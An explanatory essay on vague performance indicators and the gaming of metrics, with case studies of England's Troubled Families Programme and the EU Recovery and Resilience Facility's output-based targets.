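# Underspecified Performance Indicators and the Gaming of Evaluation Metrics

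## What a performance indicator must state

A performance indicator is a quantity or observation that people use to judge whether a programme or system is achieving its aim. Governments attach indicators to budgets, funders to grants, and companies to bonuses. In artificial intelligence (AI), developers and buyers judge what a model can do partly by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Almost every indicator is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, and a proxy can rise while the thing it stands for does not change. Sometimes this happens because the indicator omits so much that nearly any activity would satisfy it, and sometimes because people try to raise the number itself when money or reputation depends on it.

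### From inputs to impact

Suppose a town council pays for free swimming lessons because too few local children can swim. The money, the instructors and the hours of pool time are the inputs, and the lessons are the activity. The output is what the lessons directly produce, such as 400 children who have finished a ten-week course. The outcomes are the changes the council wants, such as more children who can swim and, eventually, fewer drownings. Impact is the part of an outcome that the programme caused, compared with what would have happened without it. If 300 of the 400 children can swim a length at the end, but 180 of those would have learned anyway from parents or at school, the impact is 120 swimmers.

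Evaluators call this sequence a results chain. *Reporting on Outcomes*, a paper by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada on how government programmes should report to Parliament, distinguishes outputs from outcomes by how much control managers have over them. Managers largely control their outputs, but factors outside the programme also influence outcomes. Officials are therefore more comfortable answering for outputs, and reporting systems have relied heavily on them.

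A programme need not always measure its final aim. The Canadian auditors give the example of an anti-smoking programme, whose final aim is better health. Researchers have established the link between smoking and health so firmly that the programme need only measure smoking. Few programmes can rely on a link that strong. The council would need some evidence that being able to swim a length of a heated pool helps a child who falls into a river.

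*The problems, progress, and potential of performance reporting* (Office of the Auditor-General of New Zealand, 2021) illustrates the chain with a family that saves money, buys a boat, catches fish and is well fed. It adds that this model suits organisations that control their results and can define them easily. The model fits badly where several organisations share responsibility for an outcome, and it leaves out whether officials treated people fairly and honestly.

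### The parts of a complete indicator

Suppose the council's annual report lists one achievement, "capacity strengthened". No fact about the town's children could contradict that. "400 children trained" is better because it includes a quantity, but it measures an output, so the council would meet it by holding the lessons even if nobody learned to swim. "More children able to swim" describes an outcome but doesn't specify how many children, which ones, since when, or what counts as swimming.

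A version that the council could fail to meet might read: "By 31 July 2028, 70% of the ten-year-olds living in the town will swim 25 metres unaided in deep water, up from 45% in July 2026." The council would add that examiners who do not work at the pool will test a random sample from the school rolls in both years and run the same tests in a neighbouring town without free lessons.

| Part | In the swimming indicator | What its absence allows |
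|---|---|---|
| Quantity and definition | Share who swim 25 metres unaided in deep water | Counting a child who crosses the shallow end with a float |
| Population | All ten-year-olds who live in the town | Counting only those who finished the course |
| Baseline | 45% in July 2026 | Taking credit for children who could already swim |
| Target | 70% | Calling any rise a success |
| Date | 31 July 2028 | Waiting for a good year before reporting |
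| Data source | Tests of a random sample from the school rolls | Choosing whichever records look best |
| Who measures | Examiners from outside the pool | Instructors passing their own pupils |
| Comparison | The same tests in a neighbouring town | Taking credit for a rise that happened everywhere |

If the examiners find 60% in 2028, the council has missed its target. The comparison with the neighbouring town has a separate purpose, which is to estimate the programme's impact. If the town reaches 70%, a rise of 25 percentage points, while the neighbouring town goes from 44% to 64% with no programme, the council has met its target, but a rough estimate of the impact is only 5 points. One neighbouring town is a weak comparison because it may differ in many other ways. If more families apply than the pool can take, the council could draw lots for the places and compare winners with losers.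 The American psychologist Donald Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, urged programmes with a surplus of applicants to do this.

Audit offices have published similar but shorter lists. The Canadian auditors say that an ideal expectation specifies the group that should benefit, the extent of the result and the time frame. They also want measures to be accurate, reliable (other people using them would get the same result) and valid. For example, the time a car takes to reach 100 kilometres per hour is a valid measure of its acceleration but a poor measure of its overall performance. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Measuring the Performance of Government Departments* (2001) describes "technical notes" in which departments defined the key terms of their targets and explained how they would measure progress.

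The choice of what to measure can matter as much as how precisely it is defined. One British education target required at least 38% of pupils in every local education authority to obtain five good passes in the GCSE school examinations by 2004. Strong areas could not make up for weak ones, as they could have under a national average.

An indicator cannot always be complete at the start. The Canadian auditors accept that a new programme may know only the direction of change it wants, and they suggest measuring for a period to establish a baseline before setting a target. For results that are hard to quantify, they cite the US National Science Foundation, which had independent experts rate its programmes on a two-point scale. They still ask programmes to explain why they chose a looser form.

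### How vagueness helps gaming

An underspecified indicator omits something needed to tell success from failure, so a program can honestly report success when it has produced no result. For example, a swimming program can report "400 children trained" without having taught any of them to swim. Gaming, by contrast, means improving a reported measure by means that do not improve, or that harm, what the measure stands for. An instructor who tells the weakest swimmers to stay home on test day is gaming the measure.

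In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, David Manheim (2018) separates the problem of bringing a metric closer to the real goal from the later problem of stopping people from exploiting whatever gap remains. He traces much bad measurement to goals that an organisation never settled. Managers who have not agreed what they want tend to measure what is convenient. For example, they may count the lines of code a programmer writes because that is easier than judging how well the code works.

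Vague indicators are easier to game because each part missing from the definition leaves a choice to whoever writes the report, often after the results are in. The gaming is also hard to prove, since no rule forbids the choice. Campbell passed on what he made clear were rumours about American compensatory education, the extra teaching that schools gave to disadvantaged children. Staff supposedly gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger. Others supposedly taught only the children with the lowest first scores. Some of those children had scored low because they had a bad day, and their scores would tend to rise on a second test whatever anyone taught them. Untaught children with equally low first scores would have shown the same rise. Both tricks depend on a loose baseline or a missing comparison.

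An indicator can still be gamed after its missing parts are filled in. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught pupils who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on a very definite measure, each pupil's gain on an achievement test. According to Campbell, the contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, and an outside evaluator discovered this. The contractors argued that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that one test.

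Managers can also game the target itself. The Canadian auditors describe two ways: setting a target they already know they will meet, and changing the targets every year so that nobody can assess progress. Even a fully specified indicator doesn't prevent the first, so the auditors want programmes to explain how they arrived at a target as well as what it is.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

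People usually discuss gaming as Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began setting money supply targets to control inflation. Each bank chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The usual source for the wording is *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's copy of his account, he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He adds that authorities who have set a target want to show success, and may ignore manipulation they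 see by those they regulate.

Campbell's version concerns social indicators such as crime rates and test scores. The more people use such an indicator for decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the social processes it is meant to monitor. His evidence on American police departments illustrates both effects. Superiors judged some departments by their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which made the rate inaccurate. They could also distort both the rate and the justice process by arranging lighter sentences for burglars who confessed to a long list of unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed. Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal.

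The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to reach it, the less it distinguishes one student from another. She took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had put the law in nearly the same terms in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996).

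The three formulations make different claims. Goodhart described a statistical relationship that breaks down under pressure, even if nobody is dishonest. Campbell said that the more an indicator is used, the more it is corrupted, and only his law includes damage to the underlying work. Strathern's sentence lacks qualifiers such as "tends to" or "the more", so it covers every target equally, which is probably too strong if taken literally. Campbell thought that the US census and the cost-of-living index had resisted distortion fairly well, even though the government used the index in its decisions, and he wanted researchers to study why.

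### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. In its model, a regulator cannot see the true goal, G, and so accepts only cases in which the metric, M, is above some threshold.

Regressional Goodhart arises because M is G plus some noise. A case with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has positive noise, so G is usually lower than M suggests. If goal and noise are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped) with equal variance, the best estimate of a case's true value is halfway between its score and the average. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier statement of the scheme, gives an example from basketball, where height correlates with ability but the best player is not the tallest. This effect occurs with every inexact metric. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value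 alignment* (2024) calculates that the harm depends on how the noise is distributed. With normally distributed noise, the effect is very weak. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large true values, a higher M goes with a lower G among the top scores.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limit, so measured speed can fail to predict storm damage in a hurricane even if it did so in ordinary weather.

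In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. For example, if a developer uses wind measurements to decide where to put windmills and then builds many in one place, the windmills change the wind there.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

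The mechanisms often occur together, but only the adversarial one requires someone to act against the regulator's purpose. A number can therefore stop tracking its goal while everyone behaves honestly, and an investigator who looks only for cheating would find nothing wrong.

### What public auditors have found

Governments have known for decades that they should measure outcomes. By the National Audit Office's count, the share of British departments' headline targets that addressed outcomes rose from 15% in the spending plans for 1999–2002 to 68% in those for 2001–04. Some departments also looked for perverse effects before setting targets. The Department of Trade and Industry rejected a target for fewer small-business failures because its economists argued that a high rate of turnover could be a sign of a healthy economy.

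The weaknesses have persisted elsewhere. The Australian federal framework defined a key performance indicator as a measure of how effectively a programme achieved its objectives. Yet the Australian National Audit Office's *Pilot Project to Audit Key Performance Indicators* (2014) breaks down the reasons for having key indicators that did not measure effectiveness.

The Auditor-General's Office in the Australian state of Victoria examined all eight of the state's departments, three of them in detail, and concluded that they did not measure or report their performance well. The budget papers contained too many measures of inputs and processes, and many of the output measures were badly constructed. Audits over the previous 20 years had found significant and persistent weaknesses, including weak links between departments' objectives and how they measured success. One of the office's 11 recommendations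 was that departments keep complete data dictionaries, which define each measure. The office also called for a "root and branch" review of the whole reporting framework because it found the same faults in every audit.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the pattern. The New Zealand auditors studied the annual reports of 33 public organisations and their own audit findings on 51, and judged that public organisations took their reporting duties seriously. Three decades after New Zealand's reforms of the late 1980s, organisations were spending considerable time and money on performance reports, but they still reported more on what mattered to them than on what mattered to the people they served.

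## The Troubled Families Programme and its 99% success rate

The measure of success in England's Troubled Families Programme had most of the features that auditors found missing elsewhere: written definitions, numerical thresholds, a target and a deadline. But it had no comparison group, and councils themselves reported the results they were paid for. By May 2015, according to government figures, councils had "turned around" 116,654 of 117,910 families, or 99%. In October 2016, independent evaluators reported no consistent evidence that the programme had affected work, benefits, school attendance or crime.

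### Where the target came from

After the riots of 2011, the prime minister, David Cameron, promised £448 million to change the lives of about 120,000 "troubled families". The Department for Communities and Local Government ran the programme through England's 152 upper-tier councils, the larger local authorities. Councils usually gave each family a keyworker, who dealt with the whole family and coordinated the other services. The objective was to turn around 120,000 families between 1 April 2012 and 31 May 2015, according to the National Audit Office's *Programmes to help families facing multiple challenges* (2013).

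The figure of 120,000 came from a 2005 survey and described a different group from the families the programme selected. According to Day, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*, it was an estimate of how many families had five of seven disadvantages: no parent in work, bad housing, no parent with qualifications, a mother with mental health problems, a parent with a long-standing illness or disability, a low income, and too little money for basic food and clothing. The list did not include crime or truancy, but the programme selected families by crime, school attendance and benefit claims. Nobody had estimated how many families in England met those criteria. The department divided the 120,000 among the councils by population, deprivation and child wellbeing, and every council agreed to find its share.

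Manchester's target was 2,385 families, and it reported turning around exactly 2,385. Portes, one of the evaluators, argues in a personal article, *The Troubled Families Programme*, that numbers with no basis in reality became targets, then successes, then payments. *The Troubled Families Programme (England)*, a briefing for members of Parliament by Bate and Bellis (2019), records that 132 of the 152 councils reported a success rate of 100%, and only Cornwall and Lancashire reported less than 90%.

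A council could report a 100% success rate even if many of the families it worked with made no progress, provided it worked with enough families beyond its quota. Louise Casey, who had directed the programme, told MPs that councils had worked with extra families in order to meet their targets. According to Day and colleagues, 129,124 families had received help by December 2014. The 99% figure is therefore a share of the quota, and dividing the successes by the number of families helped gives about 90%.

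### The tests for entry and for success

A family entered the programme automatically if it had all three of the problems below. A family with two of them could enter if it also met a local criterion, such as domestic violence or a child at risk of going into care.

| Problem | How a family qualified | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and anti-social behaviour | A proven offence by a child in the last 12 months, or official action over anti-social behaviour by any member in the same period | In the last six months, 60% less anti-social behaviour by the family and at least 33% less offending by its children |
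| School | A permanent exclusion, three fixed-term exclusions in three terms, no ordinary school place, or unauthorised absence of 15% or more over three terms | For each child over the last three terms, fewer than three fixed-term exclusions and less than 15% unauthorised absence |
| Work | An adult on out-of-work benefits | An adult who moved off benefits into continuous employment in the last six months |

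A family counted as turned around if it met either the crime and school conditions that applied to it or the work condition. A family could therefore count even if all its adults stayed on benefits. It could also count if a son still missed half his lessons, as long as his mother had kept a job for six months. Of the successes, 104,733 families (about 90%) qualified through crime and school, and 11,921 through work.

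The government's 2012 announcement, *Eric Pickles hails 100% troubled families take-up*, describes the school condition as attendance above 85%, but the rules that councils followed limited only unauthorised absence. A child who missed 14% of school without permission and another 10% through illness would pass under the rules despite attending only 76% of the time.

The tests also measured too little to justify the phrase "turned around". They left out domestic violence, mental illness and debt, and a family could count as a success after a single good half-year. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the phrase misleading because families with such serious problems could not be expected to change their lives in months. The government later replaced it with "significant and sustained progress".

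### Payment for self-certified results

The department estimated that intensive work with one family cost £10,000, and it offered councils up to £4,000 of this. It paid part when work with a family began and the rest when the council claimed a success. The upfront share was 80% in 2012/13, 60% the next year and 40% the year after, so the sum that depended on results rose from £800 to £2,400 per family. In the first year, a council received a total of £3,900 for the crime and school results, and another £100 for progress towards work, such as joining a government employment scheme. A job that met the work condition earned the full £4,000.

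Councils certified their own results, and the department carried out spot checks. An auditor could check that a child's attendance record met the threshold, but the record did not show why the child had gone back to school. Some councils that were behind on their targets searched for families who had already improved with help from other services and claimed those families retrospectively. The improvements may have been real, but the programme had not produced them. Day and colleagues describe this practice as rare.

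Outsiders could check only some of the claims against national records. In a sample of 17,184 families, councils reported that 92.7% met at least two of the national entry criteria, but the evaluators could confirm this for only 39.4%. The evaluators did not treat the gap as evidence of false reporting. National databases had no reliable measure of anti-social behaviour, for example, and their school absence figures did not match the programme's definition. Without a national measure, a claim that anti-social behaviour had fallen by 60% relied on local records alone.

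### How the evaluators measured the effect

The department commissioned the evaluation from a consortium led by the research company Ecorys. Two teams estimated the programme's effect separately, one from government records and one from interviews.

For their volume of the *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*, Bewley, George and colleagues (2016) used lists of families from 56 councils, covering about a quarter of the families in the programme. They linked the lists to national records on benefits and employment, schooling, and crime, and followed people for up to 18 months. The comparison group was families who met at least two of the national criteria but had not started the programme by autumn 2014.

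The two groups were too different to compare directly. A year before joining, 57% of programme families had an adult on out-of-work benefits, against 28% of the comparison families. The researchers therefore used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each family was to enter the programme from its characteristics and history, then compared participants with non-participants who had been about equally likely to enter. Any difference in later outcomes between these matched groups is an estimate of the programme's impact, but it can be wrong if the records omit something that affects both entry and outcomes, such as a family's willingness to accept help.

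The second team interviewed 495 families who had started the programme about nine months earlier, and 314 eligible families who were about to start or had just started. The researchers also matched these groups. Day and colleagues compile the results, some of which are in the table below.

| Measure | Programme families | Matched comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adults on out-of-work benefits after 18 months | 45.3% | 45.3% |
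| Adults in work after 18 months | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| Adults with a caution or conviction, months 7 to 18 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Children with a caution or conviction, months 7 to 18 | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Children absent for 15% or more of the third term after starting | 20.3% | 21.2% |
| Main carers who said the family managed well financially (interviews) | 69% | 59% |

Only the last difference in the table is statistically significant, meaning it is larger than chance alone would usually produce. Programme families were also more likely to feel in control of their lives and to believe their worst problems were over. But 79% of families in each group had kept up with their bills in the previous three months. Families who received the more intensive form of help did no better than the rest.

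Some of the analyses of absence, care and offending gave significant results, but the direction of the effect changed with the statistical method. Bewley and colleagues had tested several hundred hypotheses, and about one test in 20 will look significant by chance when there is no effect. They found no consistent impact 12 to 18 months after families joined the programme.

### How 99% can improve without an effect

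The evaluators did not say that the 99% was false. NIESR, which analysed the records, explains in its summary, *The trouble with the Troubled Families Programme*, that the payment data counted all the good outcomes among participants, while the impact study estimated how many would not have happened without the programme. Evaluators call the outcomes that would have happened anyway deadweight.

The department assumed that existing programmes would have turned around one family in six anyway, so it paid councils for only five in every six. But it did not adjust the published success rate in the same way. On the department's own assumption, the programme could be credited with turning around about 97,000 families, or 82% of the target. Day and colleagues add that the one-in-six estimate was based on employment programmes and did not account for how much school exclusions and offending vary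 on their own.

A calculation with an invented probability illustrates how much this variation can matter. Suppose that a family without any help has a 30% chance of meeting the success criteria in any half-year, independently of the other half-years. Its chance of failing in all six half-years of a three-year period is 0.7^6, or about 12%, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 88%. A council that watched such families for three years and claimed each one after its first successful half-year would report a success rate of about 88% without helping any of them.

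In reality, the chance of success would vary between families. If half of them had a 10% chance in each half-year and the other half had a 50% chance, the average would still be 30%, but only about 73% would succeed at least once. Families who joined late also had fewer half-years to succeed. Even so, the department's allowance for families succeeding unaided was small. For only one family in six to do so over six half-years, the chance in each would have to be about 3%.

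Councils also tended to select families when things were going badly, which made improvement more likely, as it did for Campbell's pupils who had a bad day at their first test. This is regression to the mean, in which an unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by one closer to the average. Suppose a girl misses 12% of school without permission in a typical year, but anywhere from 6% to 18% in a particular year. The council enrols her after a year in which she misses 18%. Her absence the next year will probably be nearer to 12%, which is below the 15% threshold, whether or not a keyworker visits.

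Day and colleagues describe a selection process that fits this account. Councils screened families repeatedly and took them on when they became eligible, while some families on older lists had already found work or improved their children's school attendance by the time anyone contacted them. The share of programme families with an adult on out-of-work benefits rose from 57% a year before they joined to around 70% in the month before. Selecting families at a bad moment would produce that rise, but so would a long-term decline in their circumstances. A matched comparison group corrects for regression to the mean as long as its members were at a similarly bad point when the follow-up began.

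The department could have based the payments on such a comparison. A pilot to reduce reoffending paid only when its results were significantly better than a comparable programme's, and the funders of Educate Girls, a charity in Rajasthan, also tied payment to a comparison group. Under the Troubled Families rules, a council earned the same amount for a family it had helped as for a family that had recovered without its help.

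### The £1.2 billion in savings

In March 2015 the department announced that the programme had saved taxpayers an estimated £1.2 billion, a figure officials had extrapolated from seven councils. Bate and Bellis cite an analysis by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, which found that most of the seven had reported savings of between £6,000 and £10,000 per family, but Salford had reported £18,000 and Staffordshire £49,000. The £1.2 billion works out at about £11,400 for each of the 105,000 families that ministers were then claiming, which is more than most of the seven councils had reported.

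The estimate did not subtract the programme's cost and had no comparison group. The department thought the estimate was, if anything, too low, because it left out some savings, such as those from fewer police call-outs. But councils had not collected data on every service, and in some areas spending per family on social services or housing had gone up.

A later calculation from 67 councils put savings at £7,050 per family per year. This time the department acknowledged that the fall in spending might reflect national trends, other government programmes or problems that eased by themselves. The evaluators had planned a full cost-benefit analysis but could not do one because they had found no impact to value. In October 2016 the department's most senior civil servant, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that it was "not claiming any definitive cost savings", in effect withdrawing the claim of £1.2 billion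 in savings.

### Objections to the evaluation

The evaluation had serious weaknesses. Bewley and colleagues themselves wrote that poor data imposed "quite major limitations" and that their results alone could not prove the programme had no effect. Councils had supplied incomplete records, so the researchers had to assume, for example, that anyone missing from the employment records was out of work. They could not find a good match for one of the two measures of school attendance, and too few children had criminal records for firm conclusions about youth offending. Missing data of this kind would bias the comparison only if it affected one group more than the other, and they saw no sign of that. The interviews, which used different data, led to the same conclusion about the programme.

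Timing is a more substantial problem, because about 70% of the interviewed families were still in the programme and keyworkers often needed more than a year with the hardest cases. Day and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis after 24 or 36 months. They doubted that employment would look much better by then, because successful employment programmes usually show some effect early and this one had shown none.

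The evaluators may also have missed a real effect because the two groups received similar help. Some councils had begun offering keyworkers or similar support to families outside the programme, and many already had family services before 2012. An average over dozens of councils could also hide good results in some places and bad results in others. Both points are reasonable, but neither supports the claim that the programme turned around 99% of its families.

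Staff in many councils said that the programme had improved local services by giving agencies a reason to share data, bringing employment advisers into family teams and encouraging social workers to consider the whole family. This evidence comes from interviews in 70 councils, and Day and colleagues questioned whether the improvements were deep or lasting. The department also pointed to the families' own views. Civil Service World's *Troubled Families programme under fire after damning independent study* reports that 76% said the programme had made more difference to their lives than earlier help. That fits the optimism in the interviews but does not show that the families were more often in work or at school.

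Portes replied that the department could hardly use the poor data as a defence, because it had created the problem by spending hundreds of millions of pounds on a programme it had not piloted. Rutter, in *Troubled Families takeaways*, an article for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, also argued for a phased roll-out, which would have provided a better comparison group of families in areas still waiting for the programme.

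The department had planned to publish the evaluation in late 2015 but released it almost a year later, after the BBC obtained a leaked copy. The government denied suppressing it. Rutter worried that ministers who cared only about headlines might learn not to commission evaluations, since without this one nobody could have shown that the 99% was mostly deadweight. Rutter suggested an independent evaluation office.

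### The second phase

The second phase ran from 2015 to 2020, with £920 million for up to 400,000 more families. It covered six problems, adding health, domestic violence and children in need of protection to the original three. *The first Troubled Families Programme*, the government's own overview, explains that councils would measure a family's progress against all its problems instead of a prescribed set of outcomes. This answered a common complaint from councils, but Day and colleagues warned that the lack of standard measures would make the overall impact even harder to estimate. Most councils were still paid by results.

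The evaluation improved more than the payment rules did. *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015 to 2020* describes how researchers used national records for families from every upper-tier council and planned to follow the families for up to five years. The renamed department, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, published the main results in *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015-2020* (2019).

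| Measure | Programme group | Matched comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Children in care, 19 to 24 months after joining | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Adults with a custodial sentence within 24 months | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Juveniles with a custodial sentence within 24 months | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Juveniles with a conviction within 24 months | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Adults on Jobseeker's Allowance, 19 to 24 months after joining | 9.3% | 10.5% |

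The ministry called the first result a 32% difference, which in absolute terms is eight fewer children in care for every 1,000 in the programme. Small reductions can still matter a great deal to the children and, because care and prison are expensive, to public budgets. The ministry estimated that each £1 spent produced £2.28 in benefits to society, or £1.94 excluding the uncertain effect on Jobseeker's Allowance.

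Other results were less encouraging. The researchers found no significant difference in adult convictions, juvenile cautions or claims for the main sickness benefit, and no clear evidence of an effect on employment. They did not yet have results for school attendance. Between 7 and 18 months after joining, more children in the programme group than in the comparison group were on child protection plans, which councils draw up for children at risk of harm. The ministry suggested that keyworkers had uncovered problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden. This is plausible, especially since fewer children in the programme group later went into care, but the researchers did not test it.

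These effects are far smaller than a 99% success rate, but they are much better evidence that the programme helped. They do not show that the evaluators of the first phase were wrong, because the programme had changed by the second phase, and its evaluation used better data, followed families for longer and measured different outcomes. The second evaluation also had limits. Some comparison families may have received other help, and the researchers could not say which councils did well.

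### What became of the programme

The government later renamed the programme Supporting Families. CYP Now's *Government launches Supporting Families programme and scraps 'troubled families' name* reported £165 million in funding for the renamed programme, which kept many of the old aims. For 2025–26 the government merged the programme's funding, by then £253.5 million, into a broader grant to councils, according to the *Children and Families Grant Determination 2025 to 2026* (2025).

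The programme's methods have continued in the Families First Partnership, which began across England on 1 April 2025 with more than £500 million for its first year. The government's guidance, *Families First Partnership programme* (2025, updated March 2026), sets out what councils, police and health services should provide and how they will measure progress. Janet Daby, the children's minister, wrote in the Department for Education's annual report for 2024–25, *Supporting families whole family working informing future system reform*, that work with whole families should become standard practice.

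In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Daby (2025) cited the 2019 evaluation as the basis for the new programme. She wrote that it had shown whole-family work through a single lead practitioner to be effective and to reduce demand for more expensive services. The evaluation does support the second phase as a whole, at least for care and custody. But the ministry stated in the same report that its analysts had not yet determined which parts of the programme produced the results, so the evidence for the single practitioner still comes mainly from interviews with staff and families.

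## The EU recovery fund, which paid for dated outputs

The European Union set up the Recovery and Resilience Facility in February 2021 to help its 27 member states recover from the COVID-19 pandemic. The fund had far more checks than the Troubled Families Programme, in which councils certified their own results. Governments first agreed targets with deadlines and listed the evidence they would supply. Apart from an advance, they were paid only after the European Commission, the EU's executive, judged that they had met the targets. But most of the targets were outputs, such as kilometres of railway renovated, so a government could meet every target on time without anyone learning whether people's lives had improved.

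### How the fund paid

The EU traditionally funds programmes by reimbursing recipients' costs. In 2018 it changed its financial rules to also allow "financing not linked to costs", in which it pays once a recipient has met agreed conditions (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). The recovery fund was the first to use this method on a large scale.

Each government wrote a national plan of reforms and investments, and attached one or more milestones or targets to each reform or investment. Milestones are qualitative steps, such as a new law, and targets are quantities, such as the number of homes renovated. The Commission assessed the plan, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, wrote the milestones and targets into a formal decision. The Commission and the government then signed "operational arrangements", which described the evidence for each milestone and target.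 Governments could request payment once or twice a year. They had to meet every milestone and target by 31 August 2026, and the Commission had until the end of that year to pay.

*Lessons to be learned from the weaknesses of the RRF* (2025), a summary by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reports that the plans came to €650 billion in grants and loans, with 7,115 milestones and targets. By the end of 2024 the Commission had paid out 42% of the money, but governments had met only 28% of the milestones and targets. Advances probably explain part of the gap, since governments whose plans were approved early could take 13% at the start. *The Commission's assessment of national recovery and resilience plans* (European Court of Auditors, 2022) gives another reason. Governments and the Commission negotiated the size of each instalment, and the amount did not necessarily reflect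 the cost of the work. One Czech instalment depended on two milestones and targets, and one Portuguese instalment on 114.

### A million Italians in training

For the Digital Civic Service, an investment in Italy's plan, the Council's decision set a target of "at least one million citizens participating in training initiatives". The operational arrangements called for a list of individual certificates proving that people had completed the training. Someone who left after the first session would have participated without completing it. The European Court of Auditors (2023), in *The Recovery and Resilience Facility's performance monitoring framework*, used the target to illustrate how the two documents could differ.

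The weaker wording set the condition for payment, because under the method the Commission published in February 2023, its officials do not treat the description of the evidence as part of that condition. Once they accept that a million people have taken part, they can approve the target and, if Italy has met the others in the same instalment, pay the agreed sum. That sum covers the whole instalment, with no separate amount for this target.

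Even a million genuine certificates would not show how many participants could already use online services before the course, how many still used them a year later, or how many would have learned from their children anyway. The target has a quantity, a deadline and a source of evidence, but without a baseline or a comparison it measures only how much training Italy provided.

### Easy and demanding targets

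Plans set their targets at widely different points along the results chain. The auditors compared similar measures in the plans of Greece, France, Italy, Portugal and Romania, and found the range shown below.

| Type of measure | A less demanding final target | A more demanding one |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A course developed | Participants certified |
| Cleaner industry | Projects completed | Projects completed that cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 30% |
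| Private homes | Grants to households that promise to renovate | Certified renovations completed |
| Transport | Vehicles purchased | Lower emissions of air pollutants |

Of the 740 measures in the five plans, about 5% ended with a milestone or target that did not show the work was finished. The share ranged from 1% in Greece to 16% in France. The last target for one French forestry measure was the area of forest for which the government had committed a grant. For an Italian biomedical research programme, it was the payment of a first tranche to 324 projects. Both targets measure inputs, so a government can meet them by spending money.

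Other targets were vague, and in their 2022 report the auditors found unclear milestones or targets in all six plans they sampled. Spain promised to "boost cultural activity" outside cities through at least 400 initiatives, and would prove it with a list of the funded actions and the organisations that received the money. A single concert and a year-round theatre could each count as one initiative. A German milestone required all projects under a data policy to have started. Greece often used a completion report where other countries set a number, and the auditors thought the report could be easier to satisfy.

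The same auditors credited the Commission with improving many drafts by asking for clearer wording. The Commission's guidance recommended input or, preferably, output indicators. It advised against impact indicators because they are unpredictable and depend on factors that governments do not control.

### Fourteen indicators that nobody audited

The fund also had 14 "common indicators" for the EU as a whole. A few come closer to measuring results, such as the one for savings in annual energy consumption. But three only count the businesses or young people who received support, and none refers explicitly to impact. The indicators took effect in December 2021, after the Council had approved 21 national plans. The auditors examined how 16 governments had matched their plans to the indicators and found that 36% of the measures contributed to none of them. About three in four reforms had no indicator.

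No payment depended on these numbers, so the Commission checked only whether they were plausible. In the five countries the auditors visited, no national audit authority had checked the data reported up to June 2022. In the first round of reporting, estimates made up 70% to 100% of the data for seven of the 14 indicators.

The fund's health care indicator measures the capacity of new or modernised facilities, and governments should count a facility only once its medical services are operating. Germany reported new or improved capacity for 23% of its population, but it had used the total number of patients treated in its hospitals in 2019, before the fund existed. The Commission accepted the figure and published it on the Scoreboard, its public website for tracking the fund.

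The Scoreboard also displayed how much money had gone to each policy area, such as the green transition. The Commission calculated this by dividing each country's funding equally among its milestones and targets. Italy's original plan had 527, so a reform that cost nothing and a target for a large construction project would each have counted as 1/527 of the money. The auditors called the presentation misleading.

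The checks on milestones and targets were much better. The auditors traced the data for 16 targets from first collection to the Commission's computer system and found no specific problems, although they did not test whether the original records were correct. The fund therefore put most of its effort into verifying numbers that were of little use for judging results. "We can measure progress but not performance itself," said Ivana Maletić, who led the audit, in The Brussels Times' *EU auditors disagree with Commission about monitoring of recovery fund*.

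### The Commission's defence

The European Commission's formal reply, also called *The Recovery and Resilience Facility's performance monitoring framework*, relies mainly on the regulation that created the fund. The regulation defines milestones and targets as measures of progress towards a reform or investment and does not require them to cover completion. The Commission thought requiring a completion target for every measure would have burdened governments for little benefit. It did not consider the differences in ambition a flaw, because each target was tailored to a particular measure in a particular country.

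The Commission distinguished monitoring from evaluation. The common indicators should capture results as far as possible, but the regulation leaves impact to two separate evaluations, the second due by the end of 2028. The Commission defended the use of estimates, saying they were often the best data available and that waiting for final figures would leave out real progress. It said it had no power to change or refuse the indicator data that governments submitted, and could not report actual spending because governments were not required to declare it.

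This is a fairly convincing legal defence, but it does not settle whether the regulation required enough, which was the auditors' larger concern. The regulation describes the fund as performance-based but never defines performance. The auditors use the word to mean how well a programme has met its objectives and whether it provides value for money.

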